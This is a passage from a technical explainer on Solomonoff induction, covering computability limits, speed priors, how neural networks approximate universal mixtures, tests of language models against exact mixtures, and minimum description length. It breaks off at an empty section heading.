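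The sequence may look ordinary. Laplace's rule, for example, gives a 1 the probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* ones in *n* symbols. The two symbols start out tied, so we add a 0. The rule now gives a 1 probability 1/3, so we add a 1, and the symbols are tied again. Continuing like this gives 010101…, the pattern of the alternating light. After 16 symbols, the total loss is 17.7 bits for Laplace's rule, slightly more than for a fair coin, and zero for model A, which always alternates.

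Adding the missing pattern to the predictor does not solve the problem. Suppose we give half the prior weight to Laplace's rule and half to alternation. The same construction now starts with a 1, which rules out alternation, and produces 10010101…. This is the old pattern with 10 in front, and the new predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that systematically adding such opponents makes a predictor much slower and still leaves it open to infinite regret against a new one. The new opponent needs only about as much computing time as the predictor it beats.

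The Solomonoff mixture *M* avoids this failure only because it isn't computable. If it were, we could build a computable sequence on which it lost at least one bit per symbol, so its total loss would grow without limit. That is impossible, because its total loss on any computable sequence is at most the length of a program for that sequence.

### What an algorithm can approximate

No algorithm can compute *M*(*x*), but an algorithm can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup> to its estimate whenever it finds a minimal program *p* that prints *x*. The estimate never falls, and it converges to *M*(*x*). At any moment it gives a lower bound on *M*(*x*) but no useful upper bound, because programs that have not yet printed *x* may still do so.

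Putnam's argument does not apply to Levin's semimeasures. To build the opposing sequence, we need to know that a symbol's probability is at most 1/2, but rising estimates give only lower bounds on that probability. The class of semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below can therefore contain a member that dominates all the others.

But a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, *M*(*xa*)/*M*(*x*), and the ratio can move in either direction as the estimates rise. For example, suppose a search finds the earlier toy machine's programs in the following order, and we want the probability that a 0 follows 01.

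| The search finds that | Estimate of *M*(01) | Estimate of *M*(010) | Forecast of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| program 0 prints 010 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| program 11 prints 01 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 67% |
| program 1001 prints 01 | 13/16 | 1/2 | 62% |
| program 10010 prints 010 | 13/16 | 17/32 | 65% |

The toy machine has no other programs for these strings, so 65% is final. On a universal machine, more programs can always turn up.

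A quantity is limit computable if an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to it, even if the estimates move up and down and nobody can tell how close they are. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the forecasts of *M* are limit computable and that no algorithm can approximate them from below. After Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the probabilities add up to one, *M* itself is also only limit computable.

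Removing the programs that stop printing makes the ranking harder to compute. On some reference machines, what remains isn't even limit computable, so no ordinary computer can produce approximations that converge to it. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Hutter's agent AIXI isn't limit computable either, although a version that accepts slightly less than the highest expected reward is.

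Sterkenburg has a shorter proof that no algorithm can approximate the forecasts of *M* from below. Suppose one could. We could then build a sequence that starts with a run of 1s. At every point in the run, we refine the estimate of the probability that *M* gives to another 1, until one of these estimates exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because a short program prints 1s forever and *M* learns to predict it. We put a 0 at that point, continue with 1s until it happens again, put in another 0, and so on. Each search ends, so the whole sequence is computable, but *M* loses more than one bit at each of infinitely many 0s, which contradicts its regret bound. Putnam's construction needs an upper limit on a probability, whereas this one only needs to confirm that a probability is above 1/2, which rising estimates can do.

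Anyone forecasting with these estimates has to stop refining them at some point, and Sterkenburg argues that there is no good way to choose when. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, we can't actually obtain the forecasts. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method doesn't help either, because Putnam's argument also applies at that level and every higher one.

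Sterkenburg argues that one could just as well say *M* fails both of Putnam's conditions as call it the best compromise between them. If we drop the demand for computability, he sees little reason to prefer *M* to a plain mixture of all computable probability distributions, whose forecasts, unlike *M*'s, add up to one.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't use both of their standard replies to its two best-known problems. The first problem is that forecasts depend on the reference machine, and defenders reply that the forecasts of different mixtures converge as data accumulate. Nobody can compute these forecasts, which is the second problem, and the reply is that computable approximations exist. Neth's reason is that the approximations need not converge to one another.

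The convergence of Solomonoff mixtures depends on their giving positive probability to the same events, which they do because each dominates the other. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences can differ between predictors.

Suppose Ana uses Laplace's rule as a crude approximation, while Ben uses the mixture that gives half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to alternation. If the light keeps alternating, Ben soon becomes almost certain of every symbol, while Ana's probability for the correct symbol never rises above 1/2. Ben's probability that the light will alternate forever approaches one, but Ana's stays at zero. Ben gave this long-run disagreement a 50% chance before the first observation. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one forecaster gives positive probability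 to something another rules out, the first must give some probability to complete disagreement in the long run.

If we required all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, they would all assume that some computable patterns never occur. Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

Another answer is that *M* represents the forecaster's real beliefs, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but doubts that any person or machine could have an uncomputable prior, since a physical system can apparently only represent and act on a computable one. This doubt seems right for a machine whose forecasts all come from the approximation.

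However, Ana and Ben risk permanent disagreement only if at least one of them has left out the true source. *M* leaves out no computable source, but anyone who builds an approximation has to decide which sources to leave out.

### Is *M* a useful ideal?

Solomonoff thought his method could be a "gold standard" for induction systems even though it can't be computed. The usual way to approximate it is to limit the length and running time of the programs in the mixture. The approximation approaches *M* as these limits increase, so on this view machine learning can progress towards the ideal as computers improve. Philosophers similarly defend ideal standards of rationality as something for limited human reasoners to approach. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend aiming for the regret bound of *M* in general-purpose AI systems, at least against competing predictors that use far less computing power.

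Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation of *M* on some reference machine. For example, a machine could run Laplace's rule immediately if its first input bit is 0, and wait a billion steps before behaving like an ordinary universal machine if the bit is 1. This machine is universal because it can eventually run every program. But if we limit programs to a million steps, only Laplace's rule has time to produce anything, so the approximation is Laplace's rule. A larger limit would improve the approximation on this machine, but the advice to approximate *M* leaves open which machine to use and which approximations are better in the short run. Sterkenburg thinks this advice amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

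The objection is less damaging if we fix the machine before choosing the limits. A mixture of all programs of up to 100 bits that run within some time limit has a regret of at most 100 bits against each of them. Laplace's rule has no comparable guarantee. But there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings of up to 100 bits to try as programs. Someone also still has to choose the machine and the limits, and the mixture has no guarantee against a program that is slightly too long or too slow.

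### Charging for running time

Instead of a fixed time limit, we can add a charge for running time to each program's score. Levin proposed a measure of this kind, called *Kt*:

*Kt*(*x*) = the minimum of length(*p*) + log<sub>2</sub>(running time of *p*) over all programs *p* that print *x*.

Doubling a program's running time thus costs as much as adding one bit to its length.

The logarithm comes from a program search that runs in phases. In phase *i*, each program of *L* bits, for *L* up to *i*, runs for 2<sup>*i*−*L*</sup> steps. In phase 30, for example, a 20-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 28-bit program gets four. A program that needs *t* steps to print *x* succeeds once *i* reaches *L* + log<sub>2</sub> *t*, so *Kt*(*x*), rounded up, is the first phase in which a program prints *x*.

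Schmidhuber turned this idea into a prior in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He objected that *M* gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike show that, up to a constant factor, his prior gives each program the weight 2<sup>−2*L*</sup>/*t*, which in effect counts every bit of length twice. They also propose a variant with weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>/*t*, which matches *Kt* directly.

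Suppose two programs, Slow and Fast, both reproduce the light's record exactly. Slow is 20 bits long but works out every symbol from scratch, so it needs *n*<sup>2</sup> steps to print *n* symbols. Fast is 28 bits long but stores intermediate results, so it needs only 4*n* steps. The table gives their scores in bits, and lower is better.

| Symbols | Slow, length only | Fast, length only | Slow, *Kt* charge | Fast, *Kt* charge | Slow, Schmidhuber's prior | Fast, Schmidhuber's prior |
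|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 28 | 28 | 34 | 48 | 62 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 28 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 78 |

Under a universal prior, Slow keeps 256 times the weight of Fast for as long as both predict perfectly. With the *Kt* charge, their weights are equal after 1,024 symbols, and Fast has 1,024 times the weight of Slow after about a million. Under Schmidhuber's prior, Fast overtakes Slow only after 262,144 symbols, because its extra length counts double. If the programs first disagree after a million symbols, the forecast depends on the prior. Considering only these two programs, Slow's prediction has a probability of 99.6% under the universal prior and 0.1% with the *Kt* charge.

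Penalizing running time makes the choice of reference machine matter more. One machine can simulate another with a translator of fixed length, but it may need many more steps. If the new machine squares every running time, every time penalty doubles, and Fast catches up with Slow after only 64 symbols. For a program whose running time keeps growing, the difference between machines is no longer limited to a constant number of bits.

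The time penalty also makes the prior assign a high probability to the data ending soon. Under the variant, all the strings that no program can print within *t* steps have a combined probability of at most 1/*t*. Printing a million symbols takes at least a million steps, so the prior probability that the data will ever get that long is at most one in a million. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* applies the speed prior to the history of the universe and accepts a similar conclusion, that history has at most a 50% chance of lasting beyond the current phase of the search. This matters less for prediction, because we can compare the probabilities of the two possible next symbols and ignore the chance that neither appears.

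### What the speed priors guarantee

Schmidhuber's prior had no general loss bounds until Filan and colleagues studied it together with their own variant. Their results apply to sources that run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of symbols.

If such a source is deterministic, the number of wrong predictions under either prior grows at most logarithmically with the record's length. The variant's total log loss is at most the *Kt* score of any program that predicts the record perfectly. In the example, Fast's score limits the loss to 50 bits after about a million symbols, so the variant makes at most 50 wrong predictions. This limit rises by one whenever the record doubles in length. The limit for *M* stays at 20, Slow's length in bits, however long the record gets.

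For noisy sources, the two priors differ. Let *E* be the expected number of wrong guesses made by a forecaster who knows the source. The variant's expected number is then at most

*E* + 2*D* + 2√(*E* × *D*),

where *D* grows at most with the logarithm of the record's length. If *D* is 50 and the informed forecaster makes 100,000 mistakes in a million guesses, the variant makes at most about 4,600 more. It isn't necessary to compute the source's probabilities exactly in polynomial time, only to within a constant factor.

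The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior. A program for noisy data has to include the coin-toss results, and the prior also counts those bits twice. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the proof therefore gives a regret bound of about 1,000 bits, which is too weak to show that the prior learns anything. Filan and colleagues suspect that the better bound is false for Schmidhuber's prior, but they leave the question open.

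Both priors are computable, but computing them is extremely slow. Filan and colleagues' method for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, which means at least 2<sup>200</sup> (about 10<sup>60</sup>) steps for a record of only 100 symbols. Their method for the variant takes doubly exponential time, so even the number of digits in the step count grows exponentially.

No method can compute these priors in polynomial time on all data. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a polynomial-time sequence on which the predictor guessed wrong at every step, but these priors make few errors on such sequences. As with *M*, a predictor that succeeds on every source in such a class can't belong to the class itself. When the data come from a polynomial-time program, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time, but the variant still takes exponential time.

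Volodya Vovk described a faster alternative in 1989. His predictor runs in polynomial time, but the user must first limit how quickly the source's running time and the information it needs can grow. It learns every source within those limits and may fail on others.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of *M* after a limited search | Convergence to *M* if the search continues forever | Any way to know the current error |
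| Mixture of programs within fixed limits on length and time | Constant regret against each of those programs | Any guarantee against other programs |
| Variant of the speed prior | Good prediction of all polynomial-time sources, including noisy ones | Constant regret, and any practical running time |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Few errors on deterministic polynomial-time sources | Any known guarantee for noisy sources |
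| Vovk's predictor | Good prediction within limits chosen in advance, in polynomial time | Any guarantee for sources beyond those limits |

### Data that only look random

Cryptography shows how much a forecaster with limited time can miss. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that for some generators no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance without knowing the seed.

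Suppose a 1,000-bit program turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. *M* loses at most 1,256 bits, because the program and seed describe the output in that many bits. A forecaster with a realistic amount of time can do no better than model B, the fair coin, and loses about a million bits. Penalizing running time changes little, because the generator is fast. If it takes a billion steps, its *Kt* score is only about 1,286. The seed adds just 256 bits to that score, although finding it by trial could take up to 2<sup>256</sup> runs.

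Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data among those the forecaster has time to run. The length of this description serves as a ranking score, and its two parts measure different kinds of information. The information in the model is the "epiplexity", the structure that the forecaster can learn. The "time-bounded entropy" is the information that remains unpredictable. The generator's output has almost no epiplexity and nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

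On this view, computation can create information. Kolmogorov complexity hardly increases when a short deterministic program transforms data, but for a forecaster with limited time the generator has turned 256 unpredictable bits into a million. Computation can also create structure worth learning. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch grid cells on and off. With unlimited time, the best way to predict the grid is to apply the rules step by step. A forecaster without enough time for that can still learn to recognise the shapes that form on the grid, and how they move and collide. The best model within a time limit can therefore be longer than the program that produced the data.

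## How close do neural networks come to universal prediction?

A neural network can approximate a mixture over programs without searching through programs when it makes a forecast. Its developers do the computationally intensive work beforehand by adjusting the network's parameters until its log loss on a large collection of sequences is low. The mixture it approximates depends on where those sequences came from.

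### Why log loss produces a mixture

Suppose we train a network on 3,200 unlabelled records of lights. Half the lights alternate, starting with 0, and half behave like fair coins. All 1,600 alternating records begin with 0101, and so do about 100 of the coin records. About 1,650 of these 1,700 records, or 97%, continue with a 0. The network therefore minimizes its average log loss after 0101 by giving 0 a probability of 97%.

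Bayes' rule gives the same number. With equal priors, alternation has a posterior weight of 16/17 after 0101 and the coin has 1/17, so the mixture gives a probability of 33/34, or about 97%, that the next symbol is 0. The network doesn't have to apply the rule explicitly, because a source that fits 0101 badly produces few of the records that begin that way and so has little influence on the best forecast.

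Li and Teng give the general formula behind this example. If we draw training sequences from a mixture of sources, then for any predictor

expected log loss = the mixture's own expected log loss + *η*,

where *η* is never negative and equals zero only if the predictor gives the same probabilities as the mixture. A network with enough capacity and data, and a training method that finds the minimum, therefore ends up as the mixture over its training sources. Each source's prior weight is its share of the training data. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new source only through the symbols it reads. Researchers call this in-context learning.

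### Training on random programs

If the training sources are random programs, the mixture is Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks this way. This works because sampling from *M* is much easier than calculating it. To sample, we only need to feed coin tosses to the reference machine and record what it prints.

Some programs run forever, so the researchers limited each program's length, running time and output. They proved that the frequencies in samples from these programs converge to the probabilities of the limited mixture, which approach *M* as the limits rise. A network's probabilities add up to one, so it learns the rescaled version of *M* that Solomonoff favoured.

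Most random programs print nothing interesting. In BrainPhoque, the tiny programming language used in the experiments, choosing instructions with unequal probabilities made interesting programs 137 times as common. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the mixture over programs remains universal with these unequal probabilities, much as it does when a biased coin supplies the input.

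"Learning Universal Predictors" reports training networks of several designs and sizes, including transformers, which underlie today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. Nobody can calculate the ideal forecasts for random programs, so the clearest test used simpler sources. In a variable-order Markov source, the next symbol's probability depends on the last few symbols, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. An algorithm called context-tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian mixture over such sources. The largest LSTMs and transformers matched its performance on 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols. LSTMs also performed well on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

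This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a nearly exact mixture when the sources are simple. The evidence from random programs is less direct. Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers could apply what they had learned to other tasks, but neither result shows how far the networks' predictions were from *M*.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trained a second network to choose the programs. This generator writes programs in a minimal language, a universal machine runs them, and a learner trains to predict the output byte by byte. Both networks start with random parameters.

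The generator gets a high reward when training on a program's output would move the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. Output that the learner already predicts well hardly moves them, and random bytes move them in unrelated directions. If the reward were for output that is hard to predict, the generator could earn it by writing programs that print random bytes. A penalty also keeps the generator close to a prior in which each extra instruction divides a program's weight by a fixed factor.

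The learner never trained on natural data, though the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its log loss on text, images, speech and melodies still fell predictably as they used more computing power. Except on DNA, the loss fell at a rate similar to that of training directly on natural data. When the programs came from a fixed universal prior instead, the loss fell much more slowly.

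Training on a universal prior is therefore slow, at least with the computing power available to Cowsik and colleagues. Their faster method has a drawback for ranking models. The generator keeps changing which programs the learner trains on, so a program's length no longer determines its weight in the learner's mixture.

### From one sequence to a dataset

Solomonoff's theory describes predicting a single long sequence, whereas a neural network learns from many separate ones. We could join these sequences end to end, but then their order would become part of the data. If they were sorted alphabetically, for example, Solomonoff's mixture would learn to predict the sorting. Young argues that the original theory therefore describes a language model only while it is being used, not while it is being trained.

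His extension, hierarchical Solomonoff induction, starts with a weighting over reference machines, each of which defines its own Solomonoff mixture. After every complete record, Bayes' rule multiplies each machine's weight by the probability its mixture gave to that record. Prediction then starts afresh on the next record with the new weights. The order of the records doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable data supports this structure, since it shows that if order carries no information, we can treat the records as independent draws from one unknown distribution.

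Suppose we have 1,000 long records of alternating lights. A mixture of the earlier models A and B that starts afresh on each record loses about five bits before it predicts the pattern well, or about 5,000 bits in total. In the hierarchical version, some reference machines give alternation 99.9% of the weight from the start. If one of them has an initial weight of 2<sup>−30</sup>, the total loss is at most 31.4 bits: 30 for learning to use this machine, and 1.4 for the machine's own losses.

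Young proves a general bound of this kind. The excess error depends on the complexity of the distribution behind the dataset, so the average excess per record shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. He also proves that on a single sequence, hierarchical induction is the same as ordinary Solomonoff induction with some reference machine. The class of possible priors is the same whether or not the initial weighting is limited to universal machines, which is useful because no algorithm can identify all the universal ones. One step is still an assumption, because mathematicians have proved the computable version of de Finetti's theorem only for sequences of real numbers.

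In this picture, training a network amounts to choosing its reference machine. A long training set can outweigh a strange initial choice, which makes the dependence on the machine less arbitrary. Goodman's problem remains, because two machines can make the same predictions on every training record and still make different predictions about the next one.

### Small training errors and rare sources

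Real networks never reach the minimum exactly. Li and Teng ask what happens to Solomonoff's guarantee when a network's expected log loss on a whole sequence is within *η* bits of the ideal mixture's. For a source of complexity *K*, the mixture's total squared error is at most of order *K*. They prove that the network's total can be of order

*K* + *η* × 2<sup>*K*</sup>,

and that for infinitely many sources no better general limit is possible, apart from a constant factor. With *η* = 0.01 and *K* = 20, the second term is about 10,486. The ideal mixture's limit for a source with prior weight 2<sup>−20</sup> is 13.9.

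The proof constructs a network that fails after a rare beginning. The source always prints the same sequence, which starts with a string *y* to which the mixture gives a probability of about one in a million (2<sup>−20</sup>). The network copies the mixture's forecasts everywhere except at the 10,485 steps that follow *y* in this sequence, where it forecasts 50% for each symbol.

This change adds at most 10,485/1,048,576 bits, or just under 0.01 bits, to the expected total loss in training, because it adds at most one bit at each of the 10,485 altered steps and only about one sequence in a million reaches them. On the chosen source, however, *y* appears every time, so the network guesses blindly for 10,485 steps, losing one bit at each, and its total squared error is at least 5,242. A test on 1,000 random sequences like those in training would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

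If we draw test sources with the same weights as in training, the network's average excess error is at most *η* × ln 2, or 0.007. The chosen source can still have a large error because it has so little weight. An error of 5,242 on one source in a million adds only 0.005 to the average. A network could fail this badly on some rare source, but it can't do so on many of them at once without raising its training loss.

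Li and Teng also cover the cases in between, where the test sources are a family that made up only part of the training data. The table uses their formula with *η* = 0.01 to compare the network with the ideal mixture for that family.

| Test sources | Limit on the excess squared error |
|---|---|
| Same weights as in training | 0.007 |
| A family with 10% of the training weight | 3.2 |
| A family with 0.1% of the training weight | 28 |
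| One source with a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> | 7,900 |

Anyone who relies on a network in unusual conditions therefore needs to know how often those conditions appeared in training. A network with a low average loss can still fail completely in a situation that almost never came up. The remedy is to train on more such cases. Raising a family's share from 0.1% to 10% lowers the limit from 28 to 3.2, provided that the network fits the new mix equally well.

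These bounds are hard to apply to a language model. We can measure its log loss but not *η*, because nobody knows the ideal mixture's loss on human text. Even if *η* were 0.01 bits for a whole sequence of 1,000 symbols, which is extremely small, the general bound would allow total failure for any source with a complexity above about 18 bits. But this worst case assumes that the training error is concentrated where it does the most damage, and the proof gives no reason to expect that from ordinary training.

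Changing the reference machine can have the same effect as an unusual test. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most *c* bits, a network trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's has an excess error of order *c* + 4<sup>*c*</sup> × *η*. When *c* is ten, *η* is multiplied by about a million.

No real network can keep *η* finite for *M* itself on sequences of unlimited length. A trained network is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument, in Sterkenburg's short version, there is a computable sequence on which the network loses at least one bit at every step. If *η* were finite, Li and Teng's bound would make the total loss on that sequence finite. The theorem can therefore apply only to sequences of limited length or to mixtures that leave out some programs.

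### What networks prefer before training

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch argument holds even if random programs produced every training sequence. A network that does well on new inputs must therefore have had a suitable bias before training started.

In 2025, Mingard and colleagues measured such a bias on a task small enough to study closely. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits records all of a network's answers. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such strings, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and very few are compressible, so a string picked at random would almost certainly have no pattern. But when the researchers picked the network's parameters at random, highly compressible strings came up far more often.

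Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of possible functions, so only a strong bias toward simple functions can offset the greater number of complex ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias is strong enough to cancel this growth, but that it weakens when the network's random parameters vary too widely and put it in what they call a chaotic regime. By combining the bias with how well each function fits the training data, they could accurately predict which functions ordinary training would find.

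One possible cause is that some functions take up more of a network's parameter space than others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up disproportionately large regions of this space. A random search is therefore more likely to find one of them. Small networks can encode small circuits, which are related to short programs, but it is still unknown whether the bias extends to short programs in general.

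Mingard's measure of simplicity leaves the same gap. It uses a Lempel–Ziv method, which compresses a string by finding repeated pieces, as ordinary file compressors do. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that such compressors are a weak test of anything related to Solomonoff's prior. A short program, such as a pseudorandom generator, can print a long string with no repetition the compressor can use. So the experiment shows a preference for repetitive functions, which is narrower than a preference for short programs.

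### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models train mostly on text written by people. By the log-loss formula, they approximate a mixture over the sources of that text, weighted by how much each contributed. Young and Witbrock went further in 2024, proposing that transformers are bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction. In 2025, Wan and Mei argued that reducing a language model's log loss in effect approximates Solomonoff's prior.

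Wan and Mei's argument uses arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor that can store a text *x* in about as many bits as the predictor's log loss on *x*. The stored bits, the language model and some decoding instructions together form a program that prints *x*. The sum that defines *M*(*x*) includes programs of this kind, so their combined weight is a lower bound on *M*(*x*). The bound rises as the model's log loss falls.

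Zenil and colleagues accept this construction but object that a rising lower bound need not come close to *M*(*x*), because it leaves out every other program that prints *x*. In a later version, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that their programs supply nearly all of *M*(*x*). The construction is essentially the regret bound in another form, so it works for any computable predictor, even a fair coin, and does not set language models apart.

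The formal counterargument is that a network minimizes log loss by reproducing the distribution of its training data, whatever that is, and the loss formula contains no preference for short programs. If Grau-Moya's networks approximate Solomonoff induction, they do so because random programs generated their training data. Selecting or reweighting the data changes the distribution the network learns to match, while more computing power on the same training problem only brings the network closer to the same distribution.

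This argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. Training with log loss doesn't by itself turn a network into a Solomonoff predictor, though a network may still learn to behave like one. The argument also establishes little about texts unlike any in the training data. With finite data, many different networks reach nearly the same loss but predict such texts differently, depending on biases like the one Mingard measured.

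Zenil and colleagues tested actual models on a class of sources small enough that they could calculate the exact mixture. The class contains 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some print constant sequences or repeating patterns, and others derive each digit from the previous one or two. The programs are 3.6 to 20.4 bits long. The researchers gave such sequences to 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next digit.

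The main test compares each model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts using only counts of how often each digit has appeared, much like Laplace's rule. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% can never trail it by more than log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits. After 24 digits, every language model trailed by more than that on its worst sequence. The smallest of these gaps was 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the largest 128.

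A gap above 3.3 bits doesn't by itself rule out universal prediction, because that limit follows from the 10% weight the researchers chose. A Solomonoff mixture whose reference machine needs 128 bits to describe the counting code could trail it by 128 bits. A gap that keeps growing would count against a model, since dominance requires the gap to have some limit. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the gap settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits for the three models nearest the limit and kept growing for three others. This is evidence against those whose gaps kept growing, though 256 digits is too short to show that a gap never settles.

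In a second test, a model's forecasts could not have come from any mixture of the 177,591 programs, whatever their weights, in 80 of 91 runs. But a Solomonoff mixture would fail this test too, because it also gives weight to programs outside the class.

The third test measured how closely a model's losses followed program length, and the results were too unstable to interpret. Larger models came closer to the exact mixture in one family but were further from it in another. Putting a space after each digit changed one model's score from 2.47 to −1.74, on a scale where 0 is the exact mixture and 1 is the counting code. The researchers also discarded the probability that models gave to anything other than the three digits, which reached 83% in one case. They conclude that the test shows no effect of model size in either direction.

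A separate experiment, without language models, tested whether good compression leads to good long-range prediction. For each of 48 short programs, each predictor received the first 16 bits of output and forecast the next 64. Context-tree weighting had a log loss of 0.81 bits per bit, compared with 6.89 for a small transformer trained only on those 16 bits. Yet both predicted only about 54% of the later bits correctly. An equal-weight mixture of all the candidate programs that fit the first 16 bits got 75% right.

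Weighting those programs by length lowered the figure to 65%. This doesn't contradict the theory behind favoring short programs, because the test used 12 targets from each of four families instead of drawing them from the length-based prior, so the prior matched the test poorly. The benefit came from having a list of programs that contained the right answer.

### The forecast about self-improvement

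The same paper's subtitle claims more broadly that self-improvement and the singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) "are not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". This claim needs separate evidence, because a system could improve itself without resembling Solomonoff induction.

Under log loss, a network trained only on its predecessor's output minimizes its loss by copying the predecessor exactly. Training on finite samples also tends to reduce the variety of its output. In a simple model where each generation consists of 1,000 samples from the last, a standard measure of diversity falls by an average of 0.1% per generation. In a small experiment with 48 hidden programs, a system that used its own predictions as evidence was 54% accurate after 14 rounds, while one that could query the true value of the bit with the most uncertain prediction reached 100%.

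These results show that copying isn't improvement. They leave open how far away self-improvement is, and the paper gives no date or probability for it. The paper also defines symbolic model synthesis very broadly, as building explicit models, such as programs, equations or proofs, and testing them against something independent of the system's own beliefs. A purely neural system could meet this definition.

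The forecast dates from January 2026. The paper's revised version describes two frontier systems, Fable and Astra, as including model synthesis and as "no longer purely statistical LLMs". By that account, the leading developers no longer rely on the type of system described in the forecast's main condition, so the warning offers little reason to think that self-improvement is distant.

In another example from later in 2026, AI contributed to the theory of how AI learns. Li and Teng reported in October that they had used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs in their paper on approximate Solomonoff induction, and that they had then checked and revised the proofs themselves.

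The self-play system that Cowsik and colleagues described in September is a harder case for the forecast. It partly fits the definition, because it writes programs that a machine runs. But its reward comes from the learner's own progress, not an outside judge, and its predictions of natural data still improved with more computing power. The researchers used natural data to help choose the settings, so the system wasn't completely closed, but the result still suggests that a useful signal for improvement can come from inside the loop.

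## How can the description length of an AI world-model be measured?

To compare two world-models by the ranking score, we need a program length for each. A trained network has no obvious program length, because it is a file that may contain billions of numbers, and no algorithm can find the shortest program that does the same job. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, instead uses a practical code chosen in advance. The best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data in that code. Researchers mostly use two kinds of code, which can give very different lengths for the same network.

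### Paying for the model first

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, and the sender wants to transmit the correct labels in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model and then the labels, using the model's forecasts to shorten them:

total length = length of the model's description + the model's log loss on the labels.

The sender picks the model with the smallest total. This is the ranking score, with a practical code in place of the reference machine.

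The sender can transmit the labels by arithmetic coding, which Wan and Mei used in their argument about language models. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first label, keeps the piece for the actual label, and divides that piece the same way for the next label. The width of the final piece is the probability the model gave the whole series, and any point inside it identifies all the labels. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) shows that the code for such a point is less than two bits longer than the log loss.

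Suppose two models forecast the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Model A takes 2,000 bits to describe and loses 0.60 bits per question. Model B takes 2,100 bits and loses 0.55.

| Questions answered | Total for A | Total for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,100 | A by 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 2,650 | A by 50 bits |
| 2,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | tie |
| 4,000 | 4,400 | 4,300 | B by 100 bits |

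After 1,000 questions, B's total loss is 50 bits lower than A's, but A still ranks higher because B's code is 100 bits longer. This ranking makes sense if someone chose B because it fitted those questions. The extra 100 bits allow up to 2<sup>100</sup> variants, and a search through that many could easily find one that gains 50 bits by luck.

The case for A is much weaker if the developers finished both models before anyone asked the questions. If A were the true source, the chance of B getting 50 bits ahead would be at most 1 in 2<sup>50</sup>. A held-out test, which scores models on data that nobody used to fit or choose them, would therefore favour B long before question 2,000. The two methods disagree because the table counts B's whole program but leaves out the earlier data that B's developers used to write it. Someone who already has both files needs only one bit to say which one to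 use. Ebtekar and colleagues would call this person's position an information vantage point, and from it the totals after 1,000 questions are 601 bits for A and 551 for B.

Likewise, naming one of 1,000 finished models takes about ten bits, however long the models are. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a validation set (held-out data used to choose between models) can in some ways make any class of models effectively small. Counting a model's length is therefore most likely to help when there is little data to hold out, or when the model will face conditions that the held-out data don't represent.

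### Why parameter counts swamp the score

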